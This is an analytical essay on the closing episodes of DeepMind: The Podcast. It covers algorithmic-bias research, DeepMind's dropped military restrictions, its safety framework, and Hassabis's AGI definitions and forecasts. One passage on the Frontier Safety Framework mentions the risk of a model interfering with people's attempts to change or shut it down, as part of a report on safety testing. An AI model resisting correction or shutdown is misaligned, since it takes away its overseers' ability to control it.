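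Both sides had their figures right. Suppose a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 100 where 50 will reoffend, it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20, or 40% of the 50 who won't. In a group of 100 where 30 will reoffend, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 12, or 17% of the 70 who won't. The score is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no imperfect score can avoid this kind of conflict when the groups' reoffending rates differ. In Broward County the recorded rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

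Northpointe's reply therefore answers the charge that the scores meant different things for different races. It doesn't show that the system was fair to use, since someone kept in jail because of a wrong rating doesn't benefit from the score being reliable on average. The records may also be biased, because they show whom the police caught. To study this problem, Isaac and Kristian Lum fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into a program that predicts where crime will happen in 2016. Police following its predictions would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. Chiappa and Isaac later argued that people debating COMPAS had paid too little attention to why the data differed between groups.

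Joy Buolamwini's spoken-word piece is about a more fixable kind of bias. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph, on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Two standard collections of face photographs were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a developer could get a good overall result and miss the problem. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2019, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. Better accuracy doesn't determine whether anyone should use face analysis in a given place, and it can make surveillance more effective.

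### Hassabis on military work and surveillance

In the final episode, Fry asks DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether any amount of caution can stop bad actors. He replies that the AI of 2019 was too limited to be very dangerous, which gave researchers time to agree on principles. DeepMind had already committed to avoiding some uses of AI, such as surveillance and military applications. Hassabis thought AI should not be used for these purposes at all, "and we certainly wouldn't do it ourselves".

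Google had similar, somewhat narrower rules. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms. Google removed these restrictions on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

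After the rules changed, the US Defense Department gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, with similar ones for three other AI companies. That December it chose Google's Gemini, which DeepMind develops, as the first model on a new AI service for its staff. Much of this is office work rather than weaponry, but Hassabis had used the word "military" in his 2019 commitment, which no longer holds in the form he gave it. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in May 2024, before the rules changed, asking the company to end its military contracts.

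Fry also asks whether DeepMind needs the public's trust. Hassabis says public discussion is "really critical" and that society has to decide how people use AI. Neither mentions the Royal Free, which would have been an obvious case to raise. This London hospital trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for work on a kidney-injury app, and in 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by doing so.

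### Publishing, rules and looking inside networks

Hassabis tells Fry that DeepMind has "always published everything we've done" and that the best protection against competitors is to keep innovating faster than they do. He is less sure about safety, and says researchers would have to consider whether sharing knowledge freely was still acceptable when a method had dangerous uses.

DeepMind did become more secretive, but apparently more for the commercial reason he had played down. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its checks on papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. In May 2024 it had also described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without releasing the code, which it made available for academic use six months later, after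 more than 1,000 scientists complained.

Hassabis looks to biology as a model for rules, because scientists, regulators and the public have spent decades agreeing on what is safe there. The usual example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms after voluntarily pausing some experiments. Such rules do not stop everyone. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in China, despite wide agreement that nobody should try it yet. Biology had public funders that could withhold money from scientists who ignored the rules, whereas the largest AI laboratories belong to companies that pay for their own research.

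DeepMind's closest equivalent is a set of rules for itself, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), now at version 3.1. It sets out levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company tests its models for signs that they are reaching those levels, and prepares safeguards in advance. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the previous version, which added the risk that a model might interfere with people's attempts to change it or shut it down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* included a toy version of the shutdown problem eight years earlier.

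The framework is much more specific than anything Hassabis proposed in 2019, but DeepMind largely polices itself, whereas in the biology model people outside the laboratory help to set the rules. In its summary of the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April 2026 version an improvement overall, but criticised its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment.

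Hassabis also describes a project called "virtual brain analytics". Neuroscientists scan people's brains to see which parts are active during a task, and he wanted to do the equivalent with artificial neural networks. He hoped to understand these networks much better within a few years, and perhaps to have mathematical proofs of how to limit a system. DeepMind has since made progress on tools for inspecting networks. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large collection of programs that break a language model's internal activity into more understandable parts. In March 2025, its researchers reported that this technique did worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests, and they shifted some of their effort to other work. DeepMind's safety framework relies on testing and safeguards rather than mathematical proofs.

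### Does a voice on ethics require a technical lead?

Hassabis makes his most debatable claim when Fry asks whether other companies are following DeepMind's example on ethics. He says it is very important for DeepMind to have a technical lead, because otherwise "why would anyone listen to what you have to say on the ethics front". In his view, a country, company or person has to be close to the forefront to be credible.

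This argument has some merit, because a company that builds leading systems knows how they fail and can put safety methods into them. Leike made a related argument in the Future of Life Institute interview that safety researchers should work inside the project that builds AGI because safety isn't something to add at the end. More recently, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told podcast host Rob Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI safe on a technical level.

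But a researcher can work inside a leading project that isn't first, and may have little influence there. Leike became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Episode 6's reading list also includes evidence against Hassabis's claim. ProPublica and Buolamwini had no technical lead in AI, yet ProPublica started a debate that led to new mathematics, and companies improved their products after Buolamwini's tests.

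The more serious objection is that every competitor can use the same argument. If only the leader can influence how AI turns out, then anyone who distrusts the leader has a reason to overtake it. This had already happened to DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2025 Hassabis applied similar reasoning to countries when he argued for dropping the weapons rule.

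Fry doesn't raise the objection in the interview. Hassabis partly answered it at Davos in January 2026, when he said he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country also stopped. That is consistent with his 2019 position, since a pause by everyone would not put DeepMind at a disadvantage to its rivals. His answer doesn't cover what DeepMind should do while others continue development, as DeepMind itself has.

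## How do the last two episodes present DeepMind's mission?

DeepMind keeps developing AI because its leaders think AGI could help with most of the other problems people face. *'It's Soon'*, a news report by Kanchwala from October 2026, quotes Hassabis's summary of the plan: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." Episode 7 is mainly about building a general learning system. In the closing interview, Hassabis explains how he came to want one, what he would use it for and how he would recognise it.

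### One system for many problems

In episode 7, Koray Kavukcuoglu shows Fry around DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross, London. DeepMind's *Towards the future* (2019) describes the aim as a single system that could handle many kinds of problem "without being taught how". DeepMind had no such system in 2019. Even AlphaZero, which could learn three board games, needed a separately trained network for each.

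The reading list includes a paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that tries to define machine intelligence mathematically. Their score for an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, meaning any task that gives rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and Σ sums over all possible environments. Simpler environments count for more, and one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. A perfect chess program gets a low score because it earns rewards in very few environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so it is more useful for defining "general" than for testing a real system.

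Google's Gemini models are much closer to the system described in episode 7, because a single model can write, program and interpret images. But Gemini learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is a kind of teaching. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 interview, Hassabis compared today's models to AlphaGo, which started from human games. A system that discovers knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did, would be a later and harder step.

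### A life told as preparation

Fry introduces Hassabis as "a man with a plan". At 13 he ranked second in the world at chess for his age. At 16 he was designing computer games, including *Theme Park*. He then studied computer science at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. According to DeepMind's transcript, he had long wanted to start a company like DeepMind and was "working back from the end state" to the skills he would need.

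This account probably makes Hassabis's path seem more planned than it felt at the time. He says it is hard to know whether the plan or the games came first, and that knowing games well may have biased him towards using them to test AI. His doctorate fits the plan better, because he deliberately chose to study something brains could do and AI couldn't.

Hassabis studied memory and imagination. As a games designer, he had pictured how a player would experience a change before anyone programmed it, and this felt to him like vividly remembering something. He suspected that the brain used the same mechanisms for both. In 2007 he, his supervisor Eleanor Maguire and colleagues asked five people with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach. Most described disconnected fragments.

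Hassabis tells Fry that you can't really imagine vividly without your hippocampus. This claim is too strong, because in 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events about as well as other people. The link between memory and imagination still influenced DeepMind, which tried to give its programs both.

### The brain as a source of ideas and a check on them

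Hassabis calls the brain the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and says ignoring it would be crazy. DeepMind looked to the brain for new algorithms and used it to check ideas from elsewhere. For example, engineers developed reinforcement learning before neuroscientists found something similar in the brain in the 1990s. Hassabis took this to mean that reinforcement learning could be part of a general intelligence, and so was worth persisting with when it didn't work.

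This is a good reason not to abandon a method too early. It is less helpful for choosing between versions of the method or predicting how much computing power one will need. It also doesn't count against ideas with no known equivalent in the brain. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017 while working on translation. A laboratory that backed only methods with support from neuroscience might have passed it over. Hassabis didn't insist on such support, since he expected computers to have different strengths and weaknesses from brains.

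### Patient money

Hassabis wanted DeepMind to combine a start-up's pace with a university's freedom to pursue long-term questions. He thinks a small academic laboratory would have struggled to build AlphaGo because it took a lot of engineering. Funding DeepMind was difficult in 2010 because it had no product and almost nobody was investing in AI.

European investors, he says, wanted ten times their money back within three to five years. He needed people who would wait ten or even twenty years for a thousandfold return. A thousandfold return over twenty years is about 41% a year, which is lower than the roughly 58% a year from a tenfold return over five. His request was unusual because it combined a long wait with a high chance of losing everything, and he thought only self-made Silicon Valley billionaires would accept that.

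The founders spent about a year preparing to meet a billionaire who had been a strong chess player in his youth. He isn't named in the interview, but he was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. They got themselves invited to a conference he sponsored, and then to a party where hundreds of people hoped to pitch to him. Hassabis talked about chess instead. Bishops and knights are worth about the same, three points each, but they move in completely different ways, and he thinks this tension makes the game so good. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and they got half an hour to present their company instead of a minute over drinks.

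Hassabis says he sold to Google for a similar reason, choosing "what accelerates the mission and the science". He calls himself a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, and says he would have stayed in academia if it could have supported the work. Google did give DeepMind the long-term funding it needed. The company reported a loss of about £470 million for 2018, which most research institutes could not have sustained. But the interview doesn't cover what Google might want in return, or who would have the final say if science and business conflicted. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had tried for years to win more independence from Google and failed.

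By December 2025, Hassabis openly acknowledged the conflict. Fry reminded him of a recent remark that he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer. He replied that the world had "lost and gained something". He said chatbots had brought in money and let the public try the technology, but had also started a race that made rigorous science harder. Fortune's interview with him presents DeepMind as the "engine room" for Google's products, and commercial success as vital to keeping tools like AlphaFold free. Moon FM's listing for Kavukcuoglu's November 2026 return to the show describes real-world products as "essential to building AGI". In 2019, Hassabis had said that products would follow from the research.

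In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis said that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on the broader development of AGI (ANI, 2026, *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role*). That reason fits someone who is a scientist first, but Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that the shake-up also followed model delays and several prominent departures.

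### The case for solving intelligence first

Hassabis tells Fry, a little flippantly, that whatever your question is, "the answer is AI". His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence built modern civilisation, from Manhattan to the jets that fly there.
2. It could do so because the universe follows consistent rules, which people can discover through science.
3. AGI would greatly extend human intelligence, so almost anything the laws of physics allow might become possible.
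4. Some problems are "root nodes", like the points on a tree from which many branches grow, and solving one makes many others easier.
5. Building AGI and using it on the root nodes is therefore one of the most useful things anyone can do.

The first step leaves out much of what civilisation needed besides intelligence. Hassabis asks listeners to imagine telling hunter-gatherers 30,000 years ago about Manhattan and the 747. Those people had brains much like ours, but they lacked farming, writing, trade, large-scale cooperation and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Intelligence was necessary for building cities, but so were these other things, and they took a very long time to develop. AGI might enormously speed up the accumulation of knowledge, but the water example shows why everything else wouldn't necessarily speed up as much.

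### Cheap energy and fresh water

When Fry asks for the list of root-node problems, Hassabis says he has one to two dozen but gives her only "some of the list". His main example is cheap, clean and abundant energy, which might come from fusion or from better solar panels and batteries. Desalination already turns seawater into fresh water, but poor countries can't afford the energy, so cheap energy would "automatically" solve access to water.

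The energy goals involve real scientific problems. Fusion reactors have to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, steady long enough to produce useful power. Hassabis also hopes for a solar material twice as efficient as those in use. Ordinary panels turn a little over 20% of sunlight into electricity, and physics limits a panel with a single light-absorbing material to about 33%, so doubling the efficiency would need a different design. AI could plausibly help with both problems. But the cost of solar power fell by about 90% in the 2010s without any such breakthrough, mostly through mass production, competition and government support. Waits for planning permission and grid connections now hold up many projects whose technology already works.

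The water half is weaker because electricity is only part of the cost of desalination. A modern plant uses roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity to desalinate a cubic metre of seawater. If electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the water costs 60 cents per cubic metre, electricity accounts for about 21 cents. Making it free would still leave 39 cents for building, financing and maintaining the plant. People who live inland also need pipelines, and lifting a cubic metre of water by 1,000 metres takes at least another 2.7 kilowatt-hours. Cheap energy would help with the lifting, but someone would still have to build the pipelines.

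About two billion people lack safe drinking water at home, and many of them live near a river or above groundwater. They need treatment works, pipes and a water company to maintain them, which depend mostly on money and government. Cheap energy would help dry coastal cities a great deal and make many other projects more affordable, but it wouldn't automatically give people access to safe water.

Hassabis repeated the example almost unchanged in December 2025, adding that cheap energy could also turn seawater into rocket fuel. Fry told him he had "made pretty good on your promise" about root nodes. Her praise is fair for protein structures, since he had already shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, but generous for the rest. In 2022, DeepMind had shown that reinforcement learning could control the plasma in a Swiss research reactor. It was now working with the start-up Commonwealth Fusion Systems,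 but fusion power was not yet on sale. In 2023, DeepMind had predicted 380,000 stable new crystals, though some materials scientists questioned how many were new or useful.

Medicine may be next. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned its first human trials by the end of the year.

### Better behaviour or better technology

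Hassabis says that he is optimistic about the future because he expects AI, and that he would otherwise be pessimistic about climate change and inequality. He thinks society needs an exponential improvement either in human behaviour, with more cooperation and less selfishness, or in technology. He saw little sign of better behaviour in the politics of 2019, so he wanted to "double down" on technology, although he added that people should try both.

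For climate change this is a reasonable bet, because cheap clean energy lets people cut emissions without giving up much. It is harder to justify for inequality, because a technology can make a country much richer while most of the gains go to a few owners. Sharing those gains more widely takes the political cooperation that Hassabis had little faith in, though he says elsewhere in the interview that society must make sure the benefits are fair.

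By December 2025 Hassabis seemed to think AGI itself would require better behaviour, although technology was supposed to make up for weak cooperation. In StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), a transcript of the same interview with Fry, he worries that international institutions are too fragmented to handle AGI and that cooperation looks "harder than ever". He also expects society to need new economic systems.

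### Three signposts

In 2019, Hassabis defined human-level AGI as a system that can do "pretty much" the full range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. He admitted there was no agreed definition. When Fry asked how he would know he was done, he named three signposts, all of which he thought were far off.

Natural conversation came first, and it's safe to say AI has reached it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after the episode. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and an AI model, then guessed which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. By August 2026, the Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users, according to ANI.

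The signpost Hassabis considered a "watershed moment" was a new scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold doesn't quite count, because its creators designed it for one problem and the discovery was theirs. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a better candidate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

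There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but few problems in any science are as important as the Riemann hypothesis or had gone unsolved by experts for as long. AI has passed this signpost in difficulty. Alpöge guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A sceptic could also object that mathematics needs no experiments. In the show's second season, as quoted in the forum post *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, Hassabis added a stricter sign, an AI system "coming up with its own problem that it wants to solve". The proof does not meet that standard, because Bernhard Riemann posed the problem.

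The third signpost, learning abstract concepts, is the vaguest. Seven weeks after the season ended, the researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Early language models scored close to zero, but OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. Proving the Riemann hypothesis also requires handling very abstract ideas. Doubts remain about whether models meet the "learning" part of the signpost. In December 2025, Hassabis and Legg both said that models still couldn't keep learning after training, as a person does in a new job.

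### What counts as AGI, and when

Hassabis's definition has hardly changed, but he now has a tougher test in mind. Kanchwala describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which a system would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The cut-off date stops the system from remembering the answer. It also removes most of the text that current models learn from, so a failure might be due to a lack of data. Nearly every human would fail too, so it tests for the very best human thinking.

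In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" could also match the most extraordinary human achievements, such as new theories in physics. To test for minimal AGI, he would first give the system thousands of tasks with known human scores. If it passed them all, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. A single failure would disqualify it. By this standard, a system that couldn't reliably read a simple diagram would not be AGI, even if it could prove a famous theorem.

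Hassabis gave no date for AGI in the 2019 interview. He and Legg have given several since:

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Legg | About a 50% chance by around 2030 | Around 2030 |
| March 2022 | Hassabis | Within a decade or two | By 2032–2042 |
| December 2025 | Legg | Minimal AGI in about two years, full AGI within a decade | Around 2027 (minimal), by 2035 (full) |
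| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |
| November 2026 | Legg | More than a 50% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, provisionally 65% | Before 2028 |

The last forecast comes from *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Hassabis's forecasts have moved much further than Legg's. Since Hassabis is forecasting something closer to full AGI, he is no longer clearly the more cautious of the two. Kanchwala warns that news outlets disagree about some of Hassabis's earlier figures in 2026, but the direction of his forecasts is clear.

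Both men benefit if people believe AGI is close, because that belief helps their company attract money and staff, but this alone doesn't make them wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Most experts and the public had underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Things the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is a good reason to take Hassabis's forecast seriously and to allow for some delay, though 18 months is a short record for judging a prediction about AGI.

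### What listeners hear

Hassabis comes across as a curious scientist who can barely sleep because he wants to understand the universe. This picture is appealing, and his career supports it, but it also makes it easy for a listener new to the subject to mistake DeepMind's goals for Google's. Google comes up in the interview only as the company that helped speed up the science.

Hassabis says the podcast is partly meant to help people understand AI well enough to take part in decisions about it. But DeepMind had already decided to build AGI, and neither he nor Fry says how a listener could influence that. Chatbots later did more than any podcast to show people what AI could do, and Hassabis now hopes that people's experience of AI will push governments to act. But Kanchwala reports that in October 2026 he also warned that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

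Near the end, Fry says she is normally sceptical, has little time for "overly optimistic marketing talk" and enjoys rolling her eyes at futurists. After 12 months of visiting DeepMind, however, she has decided to join Hassabis in being optimistic about AI as "a real positive force for good". This is persuasive because she sounds like someone who had to be convinced. But she had spent those months mostly with the people building the technology, on a series DeepMind had commissioned.

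Fry's reasons are that researchers were solving problems that had once seemed out of reach, one after another, and were asking important questions, including about the risks. She was right about the speed, and many experts who expected slower progress were wrong. But fast progress is a reason to expect powerful AI, whether or not people use it well, so the same evidence could have made an equally well-informed listener more worried. By the end of her 2025 interview with Legg, Fry sounded more urgent, telling listeners that AGI was "not a distant thought experiment anymore".
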